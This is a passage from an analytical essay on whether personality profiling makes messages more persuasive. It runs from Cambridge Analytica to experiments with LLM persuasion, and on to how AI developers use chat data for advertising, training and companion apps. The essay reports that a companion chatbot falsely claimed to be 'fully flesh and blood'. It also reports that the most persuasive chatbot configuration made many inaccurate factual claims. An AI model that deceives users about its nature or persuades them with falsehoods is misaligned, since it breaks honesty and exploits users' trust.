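Mistakes in the profile reduce the gain further. If the campaign puts each voter in the correct group with probability a, the gain over a single message is:

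4a + 1(1 - a) - 2.5 = 1.5(2a - 1)

A score that is right 63 percent of the time, like the one for extraversion based on Facebook likes, yields 0.39 points, or about a quarter of the possible gain. A voter file usually has a person's age right, so a campaign that matches by age keeps nearly all of whatever gain age offers. For the personality trait to be equally useful, people's responses would have to differ almost four times as much by that trait as by age.

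### Advertisements matched to personality

*Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion* (Matz, Kosinski and colleagues, 2017) reports the field experiments closest to Cambridge Analytica's method. The experiments were Facebook ad campaigns for beauty products and games, and they reached more than 3.5 million people. Facebook did not let advertisers select users by personality, so the researchers used single likes as a substitute. They treated people who liked "Stargate" or "Computers" as introverted and people who liked "Making People Laugh" as extraverted.

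In the largest experiment, a British beauty retailer showed women advertisements written for either introverts or extraverts. Women who saw the version that matched their presumed personality made 238 purchases out of 1,576,505 reached. Those who saw the other version made 152 out of 1,553,488. Per 100,000 people reached, that is:

- matched: 238 / 1,576,505 × 100,000 = 15.1 purchases
- mismatched: 152 / 1,553,488 × 100,000 = 9.8 purchases

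Matching thus produced about five more purchases per 100,000 women than showing them mismatched advertisements, an increase of 54 percent. But a retailer without profiles would show everyone whichever version sold more. The published counts also allow a comparison with that approach.

| Purchases per 100,000 reached | Introverted audience | Extraverted audience | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introvert version for everyone | 15.9 | 11.4 | 13.6 |
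| Extravert version for everyone | 8.1 | 14.4 | 11.4 |
| Matched version for each audience | 15.9 | 14.4 | 15.1 |

Matching advertisements to personality gained only 1.5 purchases per 100,000 over using the better single advertisement for everyone. All of that gain came from the extraverted audience, where the matched version led to 117 purchases and the other led to 90 among a similar number of women. Chance could easily produce a gap of that size.

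The second experiment tested ads for a crossword app on people high or low in openness. Among people low in openness, 0.96 percent installed the app after seeing the ad written for them, compared with 0.41 percent after seeing the other ad. But the low-openness ad also did slightly better among people high in openness, with 0.54 percent installing the app compared with 0.48 percent. A company that showed that ad to everybody would have done at least as well as one that matched ads to personality.

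The third experiment compared a game company's usual advertisement with one rewritten for an audience that was introverted on average. The new text raised the install rate from 0.32 to 0.37 percent. Everyone in the experiment belonged to the same audience, so some of the increase could be due to better writing, although further analysis by Matz and colleagues suggests that better writing does not explain all of it.

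Another problem is that Facebook, not the researchers, decided which eligible users saw each advertisement. *The A-B Test Deception* explains that advertising platforms optimise delivery separately for each version, so different mixes of users see them, and a difference in sales may come from the people rather than the wording. In the crossword experiment, the high-openness version reached 29,277 people in its matched audience but only 8,926 in the other. Matz and colleagues controlled for age and gender, but Facebook's software selects users on much more than that, which could make the effect of matching look larger or smaller than it was.

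In the study's favour, it measured real purchases by people who did not know they were in an experiment. It also relied on one like per person, and Matz and colleagues argue that a fuller profile would have worked better.

Political experiments with personality have mostly measured people's opinions of a message. Krotzek showed 199 Americans advertisements for a candidate and found that those matching the viewer's personality made people feel warmer towards the candidate but not significantly more likely to vote for them. The study had about 40 people in each of its five conditions, so it could have missed a modest effect. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) describes a similar gap in experiments with chatbots that asked for charitable donations. Changing a chatbot's emotional language and apparent personality affected trust and empathy but had no consistent effect on donations.

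Estimates of how many people targeting would persuade depend heavily on the outcome measured. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* estimates from a simulation that matching political messages to personality would persuade 2,490 more people in every 100,000, counting people as persuaded if they rate the message above the midpoint of a five-point persuasiveness scale. In a state with five million voters, that would be 124,500 people. If votes were as hard to win as the beauty retailer's sales, a gain of 1.5 per 100,000 would be 75 people in the same state. The larger figure is a poor guide to votes because rating an advertisement as persuasive takes little effort.

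*The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* tested iPhone advertisements written by AI. Participants whose extraversion was one standard deviation higher said they would pay $33 more after seeing the version for extraverts. The same caution applies to this result because they did not have to pay the price they stated.

### One fact about a voter may be enough

The best evidence that matching beats a single good message comes from experiments that Ben Tappin and four colleagues ran in 2022. Unlike the advertising studies, theirs used the best single message as a baseline. MIT News' *Study* describes the design:

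1. More than 23,000 people saw either basic information about a policy or one of many video advertisements. The policies were an immigration bill and a universal basic income.
2. The researchers used the responses to train a model that predicted which advertisement would work best for which kind of person.
3. More than 5,000 new participants saw either basic information, the advertisement that had performed best overall, a random one, or the one the model chose for them. The model used between one and four facts about each person.

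Choosing each person's advertisement by a single fact, such as party affiliation, was up to 70 percent more effective than showing everyone the best advertisement. Adding more facts, such as age and moral values, brought no further benefit. The gain differed a good deal between the two policies and was smaller in a second experiment that imitated a less common kind of campaign.

*Does Microtargeting Work?* (Jacobs-Harukawa, 2021) tested targeting with five advertisements opposing Joe Biden and assigned them at random in the control group. Comparing targeted advertisements with random ones is a weak test of whether profiles help. The targeted ones can do better simply because the model has learned to avoid the bad advertisements, which a campaign could do without knowing anything about individual voters.

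Tappin and colleagues' result supports the claim that matching messages to people makes them more persuasive, at least for some issues, but it is evidence against the need for detailed profiles. The study did not directly test targeting by the five personality traits. However, a campaign that gets all of its advantage from targeting by party affiliation has little reason to buy personality scores, and American campaigns could already get voter files without Facebook.

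David Rand, one of the researchers, also points out that political campaigns get much poorer feedback than shops. A shop can keep improving its targeting because it learns who bought the product, while a campaign seldom finds out whose vote it changed.

### Messages written by language models

Tappin's team had to choose among existing advertisements. A language model can write a new one for each person, which might make a detailed profile more useful. Hackenburg and Margetts tested this with GPT-4 and 8,587 Americans in 2023. Participants supplied ten facts about themselves, including their age, occupation, religion and party. Most then read a message of about 200 words on one of four political issues and reported how far they agreed with it.

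GPT-4 messages that used no personal details raised agreement by 6.20 points compared with a control group that read nothing. Messages based on the participant's real details raised it by 4.83 points, and messages based on false details by 3.12. The difference between using real details and using none was not statistically significant. On these figures, personal data added nothing to the effect of GPT-4's arguments. Using nine facts worked no better than using one.

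Results on individual issues varied around the average. The personalised version did slightly better for a message against stronger digital privacy rights, but much worse for one on sanctions against China. Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that GPT-4 may have relied on crude stereotypes of what particular groups believe. In their later *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), they agreed with critics that testing one model with one style of instruction cannot prove that personalisation never works.

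*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* found a similar result using a different method. AI messages moved attitudes by 2.5 to 4 points in most conditions, and neither tailored messages nor conversations were clearly more persuasive than a single generic message.

More recent evidence is mixed. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) measured donations in two studies. Personalised appeals raised more than generic ones in one study, and appeals written for the wrong kind of person raised less than generic ones in both. This affects how to interpret the beauty retailer's results, because the difference between matched and mismatched messages includes the harm from a bad match as well as any benefit from a good one.

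### Conversations with chatbots

A chatbot can respond to objections, so a profile might help it more than it helps the writer of a single message. The figure people often quote comes from *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), a study in which 900 people debated either a human or GPT-4. Some of the opponents received demographic details about the participant. When GPT-4 had those details, the odds that participants agreed more with their opponent after the debate were 81.2 percent higher than with a human opponent.

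That comparison changes both the opponent and the information. Isolating the effect of the information requires comparing GPT-4 with the details to GPT-4 without them. Salvi and colleagues first reported that this difference was statistically significant, but in September 2026 they published an *Author Correction* because of a calculation error. The estimated increase in the odds is 48.7 percent, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from a 2.9 percent decrease to a 127.6 percent increase.

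Dividing one odds ratio by the other gives a rough breakdown:

1.812 / 1.487 ≈ 1.22

On this estimate, GPT-4 without personal details would have raised the odds by about 22 percent over a human, and the details would account for most of its total advantage. The estimate is the most favourable to profiling among the language-model experiments, but the data are also compatible with profiling having no benefit.

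A much larger study leaves less room for doubt. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 British adults talk with one of 19 models about political issues. The researchers personalised the conversations in three ways:

- They told the model the participant's initial opinion and the reasons for it.
- They trained models on conversations that included such opinions along with nine demographic and political facts.
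- They trained a separate model to select the most persuasive reply for a person with those characteristics.

On average, personalisation added 0.43 points on a 100-point scale of agreement (confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64). No personalisation method added more than one point in any of the experiments. The average conversation moved people by 9.4 points, so personalisation accounted for less than a twentieth of the effect. Telling the model to focus on facts and evidence added 2.29 points compared with simply telling it to be persuasive. Two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart in persuasiveness. Moral reframing, which also tailors arguments to the listener by appealing to their values, did worse than simply telling the model to be persuasive.

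An average shift of 0.43 points could mean that everyone moved by a fraction of a point or that a few people moved a lot, and the number who changed sides depends on how many started near the middle. For these reasons, the 0.43 points cannot be converted into 430 people per 100,000.

The figure also measures only the effect of giving a model information before the conversation. Models without that information could still read and adapt to everything the participant typed. Someone who objects to a tax because of its cost, for example, has told the chatbot which argument to answer. The 9.4 points may therefore already include some of what a profile would provide.

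*Synthetic gatekeeping in health chatbots* summarises other political experiments, which found that talking to an AI advocate shifted people's preferences between candidates by more than video advertisements typically do. However, this comparison does not isolate the effect of personal data. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) reviewed the wider literature, but only one of the studies it covered had explicitly tested personalisation.

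### Discouraging people from voting

Campaigns also use profiles to choose whom to discourage from voting. Kim, Dahlke and colleagues studied this in the 2016 US presidential election (*Targeted digital voter suppression efforts likely decrease voter turnout*, 2026). About 13,500 people installed software that recorded the advertisements they saw in the six weeks before the vote, and the researchers then checked official turnout records. They identified 59,771 advertisements that urged people to boycott the election, misled them about voting, promoted third-party candidates or attacked a candidate their own side supported.

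These advertisements disproportionately reached non-white voters in majority-non-white counties of closely contested states. Turnout was just under two percentage points lower among people who had seen one than among people who had not, after the researchers balanced the two groups on 35 characteristics.

The study was not a randomised experiment, so advertisers may have picked out people who were already losing interest in the election, in ways that the 35 characteristics do not capture. But it is one of the few studies of 2016 that link real advertisements to real votes. The targeting it found was based on race and location. A Russian operation, for example, reached black voters by selecting Facebook users interested in "Martin Luther King, Jr." and "Malcolm X", which did not require information about personality traits such as neuroticism.

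An experiment on climate policy suggests that detailed targeting may also be better at repelling people than at winning them over. According to the LSE Impact Blog (2025), very fine targeting was not unusually persuasive, but support for climate protection fell more sharply among people who saw messages predicted to put them off. A campaign could use profiles in this way to try to divide its opponents.

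### Whether small gains matter

On one reading of these experiments, small gains still matter. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* points out that fractions of a percentage point often decide elections, and that AI makes it cheap to write a different message for each voter. A company that already holds the data can gain even 0.43 points for almost nothing. The effects can also last. A month after talking to GPT-4o, participants in the British study retained 36 to 42 percent of their initial change of opinion. Telling people about the targeting doesn't seem to solve the problem either. In *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025) showed people warnings alongside political advertisements matched to their personality, and the matched versions were still more persuasive.

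The experiments may also understate what an assistant could do with a user's history. They gave models a short list of facts about each person and a single conversation, which averaged nine minutes in the British study. After months of use, an assistant might know that a person is worried about a parent's care and distrusts a particular newspaper. None of the political experiments tested that kind of knowledge.

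The opposing view is that Cambridge Analytica and its critics both oversold profiling, and that the only wrong in the case was the violation of privacy. The people whose data GSR took would have had the same complaint if SCL had never sent an advertisement. Each study that finds no persuasive effect from profiling also weakens a case for restrictions based on powerful persuasion, but not one based on consent.

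This reading is also useful because it directs attention to what did make chatbots more persuasive. In the British study, the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions shifted people's views by 15.9 points, and nearly 30 percent of its factual claims were inaccurate. Deleting every user profile would have removed very little of that effect. A rule about accuracy, or about training models to persuade, would address it more directly.

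For Cambridge Analytica, the second reading is much better supported. The company's scores were weak, it ran its advertisements without a comparison group, and later researchers got most of the available benefit from facts found in a voter file. With AI assistants, persuasion may still be a concern alongside privacy, because matching messages to people sometimes works better than a good general message, and the long-term use of intimate information remains untested. The sixth premise is true in a modest form for profiles based on simple facts, on some issues, but it is unproven for profiles based on personality.

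### An experiment that would separate the two readings

An experiment to settle the question would have to use people with long histories on an assistant, who knowingly agreed to take part. It could ask them to do something harmless and measurable, such as voting in an election without being told for whom, or giving some of their own money to a charity. The researchers, not an advertising system, would assign each person at random to one of six groups:

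- no appeal;
- the best general appeal from an earlier trial;
- an appeal that uses age and party;
- an appeal that uses age, party and personality scores;
- an appeal that uses the person's full history with the assistant; or
- an appeal that uses someone else's history.

The same model would write every appeal, and the results would come from official turnout records or actual payments. If appeals based on full histories clearly beat both the general appeal and the one based on age and party, the worry about small gains in long relationships would be justified. If all the appeals worked about equally well, profiling would have been oversold here too. The results for the group with personality scores would show whether those scores add anything to plain facts. Appeals based on another person's history would show how much harm a bad match does.

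The difficulty is size. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of d between two groups, when a share p of people vote, each group needs roughly:

16p(1 - p) / d²

With turnout at 65 percent, detecting a difference of half a percentage point would take about 146,000 people per group, or nearly 900,000 in all. Half a point could decide a close election, yet almost every experiment described here was too small to detect it in votes. A university could hardly recruit that many long-term users of one assistant, but the company that runs the assistant easily could, and it could run the experiment without telling anyone.

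## Profiling by the company that holds the data

The company that runs an assistant could do that experiment without asking anyone for data, because it already has the data it needs. The seventh premise of the argument from precedent is that AI developers are in the same position as outside apps were in 2014. If so, the controls aimed at outside apps suit them well, but if they are in Facebook's position, those controls mostly restrain other companies.

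A company that holds user data needs no access token to use its own records, so nobody can cut off its access by cancelling a token, as they can with an outside app. Facebook could have fitted a model like GSR's to the same page likes without showing anyone a permission screen.

Facebook could still profile its users after 2018. Only two of the changes it announced in April of that year affected its own business, those on Android call records and on ad targeting by data companies. It continued to choose ads based on what it knew about each user. Advertisers can benefit from such profiles without seeing them, as AggregateIQ did when it used Facebook's tool for finding similar users.

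A service that receives data from a chatbot counts as a third party only if another company owns it, however sensitive the data are. Researchers at the University of California, Davis typed "pregnancy test near me" into 20 chatbots for *Tracking Conversations*, and 17 of them sent information to at least one third party. Gemini, Meta AI and Duck.ai contacted no third parties. But Gemini put words from the prompt in the page title and sent the title to Google Analytics, which doesn't count as a third party because Google owns both. A chatbot that shares nothing with outside companies may still send data to its owner's other services.

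### The three roles of an AI developer

AI developers sometimes receive data that another company holds. When an assistant reads a mailbox through a connector, the developer is in GSR's position and the mail provider is in Facebook's. The closest parallel to the Facebook friends whose data GSR collected is the people listed in a user's address book. OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026) says that users can upload their phone contacts, and that the company checks which contacts have accounts and tells the user if others join later. To do the latter, OpenAI must keep some information about people who have never used its services. A phone can refuse access to the address book, and a mail provider can release fewer messages, so both can limit what the developer receives, as Facebook could.

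An AI developer holds its own users' conversations. Users type them directly into its service, so no other company can deny or limit its access to them.

The developer of an AI assistant decides which apps from other companies to admit and what data they receive, as Facebook did for Kogan's app. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) warns users that Google does not monitor or secure data from custom apps they connect. Google also lets people build and share small apps in a Gemini feature called Canvas. The creator of such an app can see whatever its users share with it and save the data anywhere. A stranger could use Canvas to publish a personality quiz, although the quiz would get only what people entered and nothing about their friends.

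A developer can have all three roles in a single hotel booking, since it receives an email from the mailbox, holds the conversation and passes the dates to a booking app. The seventh premise is true only of the first role, and in the other two the developer is in the position Facebook was in.

### What developers do with consumer chats

A company's privacy policy is often the only public account of how the company uses the conversations it holds. King, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, read 28 documents from six American developers, mostly as they stood in May 2025. All six developers appeared to train on consumer chats by default. The researchers had to combine six documents to work out OpenAI's practices.

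The table gives the main terms for consumer accounts. The OpenAI and Google entries come from the companies' 2026 policies. The Anthropic entries come mainly from its change log, *Updates to our Privacy Policy*, and the Meta and Microsoft entries mainly from King and colleagues.

| Developer and date | Training on chats | How long it keeps chats | Memory | Advertising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, May 2026 | Yes, unless the user opts out | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days, with exceptions | User can switch it off | Personalised on the Free and Go plans, subject to settings |
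| Google (Gemini), October 2026 | Yes, while the "Keep activity" setting is on | 18 months by default, or 72 hours with the setting off | User can edit it or switch it off | None based on Gemini chats |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Yes, if the user's setting allows it | Five years if the user allows training, otherwise 30 days (2025) | Not specified in 2025 | None |
| Meta, May 2025 | Yes, with no clear way to opt out | As long as Meta considers necessary | Yes | Chats help to select ads since December 2025 |
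| Microsoft, May 2025 | Yes, unless the user opts out or is under 18 | For a limited period | On by default | Uses people's interactions with its ads for training |

Anthropic's policy has changed most since early 2025. Until that September, it trained on consumer chats only if users had opted in. *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (Wheeler, 2025) explains that Anthropic may now use them unless users opt out. Anthropic describes this as users choosing to allow training. *Updates to our consumer terms* (Anthropic, 2025) told existing users that they had to choose a setting by 8 October 2025 to continue using Claude. That is more than Facebook asked of affected friends, but a person who clicks through a pop-up to get back to work may not have thought about their data being stored for five years.

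Google's terms have hardly changed. Google already kept chats for 72 hours with the activity setting off, and kept those that human reviewers had read for up to three years, even if the user deleted them (Google, 2025). Google disconnects chats from the user's account before outside reviewers see them, but a chat is still not anonymous if the user has typed their name or described their job. King and colleagues cite reporters who interviewed contractors reviewing Meta's chats. The contractors routinely saw identifying details, and the reporters identified at least one user.

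OpenAI now exchanges more data with other companies. According to PPC Land's *OpenAI's privacy policy now lets advertisers send purchase data* (2026), OpenAI's privacy policy of 30 April 2026 was its first to state explicitly that it receives purchase data from advertisers and shares user information with marketing partners. OpenAI says on a help page that it gives partners "a bit of information" so they can show people ads for OpenAI's products on other sites. Google and Anthropic say they do not sell users' data, though both pass data to apps that users connect.

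OpenAI also states that it does not process sensitive data to infer characteristics about users. This limits profiling, but only narrowly, because messages about ordinary subjects can reveal many of the same characteristics.

King and colleagues found that developers typically leave business customers' data out of training unless the customer agrees, so this privacy-protecting default mostly benefits organisations that pay for it.

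### Advertising without handing over the conversation

OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT on 9 February 2026, for logged-in American adults on its Free and Go plans. It promised in *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) that conversations would stay private and that advertising would not affect answers. Cambridge Analytica needed its own copy of the data to target people, but an advertiser in ChatGPT can leave OpenAI to match ads to users.

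Reports disagree about which conversations OpenAI uses to choose an ad. Pogorelec (2026), in *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about*, reported that ads follow the current topic and not past chats. Teixeira (2026), in *ChatGPT começa a exibir anúncios e usa histórico para personalização*, reported from Brazil that they draw on chat history. The difference may lie in the settings. Cornelißen (2026), in *ChatGPT-Werbung*, found three options in OpenAI's European policy:

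- personalised ads, which use account data and past chats and require consent;
- generic ads, which use the current chat, location, time of day and type of device; and
- no ads, with additional restrictions on the free service.

Advertisers can also supply lists of people they want to reach. *ChatGPT Ads Target Your Phone Number, Email* (Cox, 2026) covers tests in which 404 Media ran its own ads. According to Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Ad Targeting by Email and Phone Number* (2026), an advertiser can upload email addresses, phone numbers or Android advertising IDs, and OpenAI checks which belong to ChatGPT users. OpenAI requires at least 25,000 matched users before an advertiser can aim an ad at a list, and does not reveal who matched. Advertisers can use smaller lists only to exclude people.

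The minimum makes it harder to single someone out, but an advertiser might get around it by combining lists. If the advertiser included 25,000 matched users and excluded 24,999 of them, only one person would remain. To prevent this, OpenAI would have to check the size of the final audience as well as each list.

Clicking an ad can also reveal part of a conversation. Suppose a fertility clinic shows an ad only in chats about infertility and uses the ad's link nowhere else. Anyone who arrives through that link has probably just been discussing infertility with ChatGPT. If the visitor then books an appointment, the clinic can connect that inference to a name, even though OpenAI never sent it any of the chat.

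Information also travels in the other direction. Buchodi (2026), in *ChatGPT now knows what you do on other websites via ad collector*, described how it works:

1. ChatGPT creates a random identifier, and OpenAI's server issues a signed token that ties it to the user's account for 60 seconds.
2. The browser stores the identifier in a cookie.
3. The user visits the website of a company that advertises on ChatGPT and has installed OpenAI's tracking code.
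4. The browser sends OpenAI the identifier together with details of the page, such as a product the user is looking at.

Buchodi reproduced this on a phone and had earlier observed tracking codes from 936 advertisers. OpenAI could then add the visit to what it knows about the account. Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT Users Could Be Tracked Across Websites Through OpenAI's New Ad Cookie* (2026) notes that nobody outside the company observed this last step, which would happen on OpenAI's servers. The token also recorded that the user had allowed analytics, so refusing analytics may prevent OpenAI from linking the visit to the account.

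Zaman and Garimella argue that a chatbot's owner no longer needs to track people on other sites, because their prompts reveal enough to profile them. This is probably true of demographics, but a conversation about running shoes doesn't show whether the user later bought a pair. Advertisers pay for that information, so a chatbot's owner has a reason to collect purchase data as well as prompts. A permission that limits what data leaves OpenAI would not stop advertisers from sending data to the company.

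Google still says it does not use Gemini chats to show ads, and promises to tell users clearly if this changes. It may change soon. *Google Gemini, in arrivo la pubblicità basata sulle conversazioni* (Dosi, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind job advertisement, uncovered by the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, for work on systems that would search conversations for commercial opportunities. No launch date is known. *Google AI Mode is getting more ads* (Sood, 2026) reports that Google already shows ads in AI Mode, its conversational search service, and is extending them to ten more countries. In the United States, the ads can now appear in answers to follow-up questions.

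### Companion apps and intimate disclosures

A companion app offers conversation with an artificial friend, partner or fictional character. Users share intimate details as part of the service, and the app needs to remember them to work well. A rule against collecting sensitive data would therefore come close to banning the product.

Some users may also mistake a chatbot for a person. In *The Ticker Tape*, Andelka Phillips, a law scholar at the University of Leicester (not the Phillips who wrote the FTC's opinion), describes asking chatbots on several companion services whether they were human. One, on a service called Nastia, claimed to be "fully flesh and blood". Many users presumably know better, but those who share secrets because they believe such an answer have hardly given informed consent.

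Character.AI, one of the best-known companion services, filed for bankruptcy protection in mid-October 2026. Phillips warns that its users' conversations, including some with very young people, could now be sold or licensed. She compares Character.AI to 23andMe, a genetic testing company that filed for bankruptcy while holding customers' DNA data.

A sale of this kind would avoid every control on third parties, because the buyer would become the data holder and would not need to request the chats through an API. The risk extends beyond companion apps, since OpenAI's policy also allows it to transfer personal data to a successor in a bankruptcy. A court or regulator could require the company to get each user's consent before a transfer and to delete the data of those who do not answer. Creditors would lose some of the value of the company, and users who missed the message would lose years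 of conversation. For intimate data, these losses seem better than a transfer without consent, which can't be undone once the buyer has read the chats.

### A social network and an assistant under one owner

Meta owns Facebook and an AI assistant, Meta AI. King and colleagues found that the company trains AI models on posts, photos and captions from its social networks, but not on private messages. Meta announced in October 2025 that from 16 December it would also use people's conversations with Meta AI to select content and ads on Facebook and Instagram. The change would initially leave out some regions, including the European Union.

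No third party receives data in either direction. Someone who uses Meta AI to plan a hiking trip may see ads for boots on Instagram, and might consider that harmless or even helpful. But a person who posted family photographs for friends in 2012 could not have expected them to help train a model. King and colleagues point out that sharing data across a company's products may break the principle of purpose limitation. Kogan's app drew a similar complaint, but here the data is put to a new purpose without leaving the company.

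Common ownership also complicates deletion. Google tells users that deleting their Gemini activity does not delete what other Google services have saved. A person who regrets a conversation may have to find out which services it reached and delete the data from each.

### Platforms that forbid AI training

Some data holders now forbid outsiders from training AI models on what their users write. Slack, a workplace messaging service, changed its API terms in May 2025 to prohibit this and to stop outside companies from copying messages in bulk. X added a similar ban to its developer agreement in June. Reddit sued Anthropic the same month, alleging that Anthropic had copied Reddit posts for training without permission. Anthropic disputed the allegation.

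On one view, these measures protect users. Reddit argued that companies with a licence have to respect users' decisions to delete posts, while companies that copy the site without one can keep the deleted posts indefinitely. The measures also stop a developer from using one customer's access to collect personal messages in bulk, much as Facebook's 2014 change stopped apps from using one user's access to collect data on that user's friends.

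The opposing view is that the platforms are protecting data they want to sell or use themselves. Reddit has licensed its data to Google, as King and colleagues note. X belongs to the same group as xAI, which trains its Grok models on public posts from X. Slack's terms hindered companies whose search tools competed with its own.

One test of a platform's motive for limiting others' use of its data is whether it accepts the same limit itself. Reddit and X do not, since their users' posts still train models, but on terms that benefit the platform. Slack has a better case, because it says it does not train generative models on customers' messages. Whatever the platform's motive, licences with deletion rules are still better for users than uncontrolled copying.

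The bans may hurt chatbot users, because each outside source that closes makes the conversations a developer already holds more valuable. King and colleagues argue that a shortage of new text gives developers a reason to collect as much as possible from their own customers.

### Hitzig's comparison with Facebook

Zoë Hitzig, a researcher who resigned from OpenAI the week its ad test began, compared the company to Facebook in a New York Times essay, which DT Next reproduced under the title *OpenAI is making the mistakes Facebook made. I quit*. She recalled that Facebook once promised users control over their data and a vote on policy changes, then abandoned those promises under pressure from advertising. She expected OpenAI's first ads to follow its principles but feared that later ones would not.

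Events since then partly support her. Within eight months, OpenAI had added purchase data to its policy, given advertisers tracking code for their websites and let them target ads using uploaded lists. PPC Land reports that OpenAI's internal goal for 2026 was $2.4 billion in advertising revenue. However, none of these steps clearly breaks the principles she listed, which were that ads would be clearly labeled, appear below answers and not influence them. So far, OpenAI has expanded the data it uses for ads more visibly than it has changed how they appear in conversations.

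Her comparison is with Facebook as a data holder and does not involve Kogan's app. She does not object to advertising itself, and her proposals concern who controls the data and who pays for the service.

### Remedies for profiling by the data holder

The most direct remedy is to limit collection. A developer could train only on chats that users volunteer, and remove identifying details first, as Microsoft says it does with names, phone numbers and addresses. But the developer still has to receive a conversation for the assistant to respond, even if it never trains on that conversation. Removing names also leaves the context, which can reveal more than a sensitive fact alone. King and colleagues give the example of a chat that shows both that a user has HIV and how they contracted it.

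A ban on certain uses would let the developer keep conversations but forbid it from, for instance, using health disclosures to select ads. Zaman and Garimella want standards that restrict how companies generate, keep and sell inferred demographic profiles, partly because advertisers could use the profiles to decide who sees offers of jobs, housing or credit. Such a ban is hard to enforce inside a system that learns from clicks. If people who mention tiredness often click on ads for iron tablets, the system will learn to show them more of those ads, even though no employee told it to infer anaemia. An assessor would therefore have to test which ads different users receive as well as read the company's rules.

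A duty of loyalty would require a developer to put users' interests before its own when the two conflict, roughly as a lawyer must with a client. Hitzig proposes a trust or cooperative with this legal duty. Her model is MIDATA, a Swiss cooperative whose members store health data and decide case by case whether to share it with researchers. But a company funded by advertising has a conflict of interest in almost every ad it shows. A court would have to apply the duty loosely for the business to survive, and the duty would then change little. MIDATA largely avoids this problem because it handles occasional research requests rather than ads chosen during a conversation.

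Hitzig also suggests a board of independent experts and users' representatives with binding power over which conversations a company may use for targeting. The board could decide cases that a general duty leaves unclear, but it would depend on the company for information, and PwC's experience at Facebook shows how much an outside body can miss when the company chooses what to disclose. Her third proposal, a surcharge on businesses that use AI for work people once did, would fund free access, which would weaken the motive for advertising. The surcharge would not address training or memory, which developers want for other reasons.

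Processing on the user's own device would keep conversations and memories off the developer's servers, protecting them from a bankruptcy sale, a leak or a curious employee. Difficult questions may still have to go to a larger model on a server, however. The developer would also still write the software, which could build a profile on the phone and use it to choose an ad there. The user would be profiled just as thoroughly, and outsiders would find the profile even harder to audit.

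Werdmuller (2026), in *ChatGPT knows everything about its users*, proposes portability, which would let people take their profile to a competing assistant. Companies would then have more reason to treat their users well. But Facebook's old API also moved data at a user's request, and it included data about the user's friends. Werdmuller suspects that chatbots profile the people their users talk about. If so, an exported profile could reveal a sister's illness or a colleague's divorce, and again only the user would have consented.

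## What the law punished and what it now limits

Regulators and courts have mostly penalised Facebook for what it said about data, whereas the remedies proposed for AI developers would mostly limit what they do with their users' data. A rule on statements makes a company liable if it describes its handling of data in a false or misleading way. A rule on use prohibits or sets conditions on particular uses of data, regardless of the company's privacy policy. Consent requirements are rules on use, because a company cannot meet them by disclosure alone.

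This matters for the argument from precedent because a company can comply with a rule about its statements by rewriting its policy without changing its practices.

### What Facebook paid for

| Outcome | Amount | Grounds | Kind of rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICO penalty, 2018 | £500,000 | Unfair processing and weak protection of data | Use |
| FTC settlement, 2019 | $5 billion | Breaking a 2012 order, partly by misleading users about their control over data | Mostly statements |
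| SEC settlement, 2019 | $100 million | Misleading investors about the risk of misuse | Statements |
| Users' class action, 2022 | $725 million | Invasion of privacy, breach of contract, concealment and other claims | Both |
| Shareholders' lawsuit, 2025 | $190 million | Directors' failure to oversee the company | Neither |
| Settlement with states and territories, August 2026 | $459.3 million | Claims similar to New Mexico's | Mostly statements |
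| New Mexico judgment, October 2026 | $25 billion | 26 misleading statements | Statements |

Only the smallest penalty, the ICO's, clearly applied a rule on how data may be used. The ICO found that Facebook had let developers obtain data without clear enough consent and had not checked their apps properly, and it imposed the largest fine the law then allowed. Facebook appealed, then paid in October 2019 without admitting liability. The GDPR, which took effect in May 2018, would have allowed a fine of up to 4 percent of worldwide annual revenue, or about $1.6 billion based on Facebook's 2017 revenue.

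The FTC could demand $5 billion only because Facebook was already under the 2012 order, since the agency generally cannot fine a company for a first deceptive or unfair practice. The order banned Facebook from misrepresenting users' control over their data. The Justice Department alleged that Facebook broke this ban by telling users they could restrict posts to friends, when apps their friends used could still obtain the posts. The order also regulated Facebook's conduct by requiring a reasonable privacy programme, and the complaint alleged that Facebook violated this requirement too.

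The SEC's case concerned what Facebook told investors. For more than two years, the company said that someone might misuse its data, although it had known since December 2015 that Kogan had misused it.

The class action came closest to addressing the affected friends' complaint. In 2019 the judge, Vince Chhabria, rejected Facebook's argument that people lose any privacy interest in information once they share it with friends. The case later settled, so no jury ruled on the question. The settlement covered everyone in the United States who had used Facebook between May 2007 and December 2022, so each person's share was small.

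The shareholders sued the directors on Facebook's behalf, so the $190 million goes to the company and is not a penalty on it. According to Kint, the shareholders alleged, among other things, that the board had overpaid the FTC by billions of dollars to protect Mark Zuckerberg from personal liability.

Most states settled their claims in August 2026, as part of a much larger agreement about harm to teenagers. Kint counts 46 states and two territories, which also gave up future claims based on facts they do not yet know. Rijo (2026) reports in *Meta books reserve for $25bn New Mexico penalty, quarterly filing shows* that the company's own filing lists about $500 million and 49 states and territories. The part of the agreement about teenagers combines both kinds of rule. It bars Meta from making misleading statements about its safety features and requires it to offer young users a feed not personalised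 by an algorithm (Smalley, 2026, *Meta pledges to overhaul kids' safety protections, pay $17 billion*).

### What the 2019 order changed inside Facebook

The FTC approved the settlement in July 2019 by three votes to two. A federal court accepted it in April 2020, and the new order then took effect for 20 years. It changed who at Facebook answers for privacy:

- A committee of independent directors oversees privacy, and Zuckerberg cannot dismiss its members on his own.
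- Zuckerberg and designated compliance officers must regularly certify that the company's privacy programme meets the order's requirements. A false certificate can expose them personally to civil and criminal penalties.
- Staff must review the privacy risks of each new or changed product before release, and record the risks and any safeguards.
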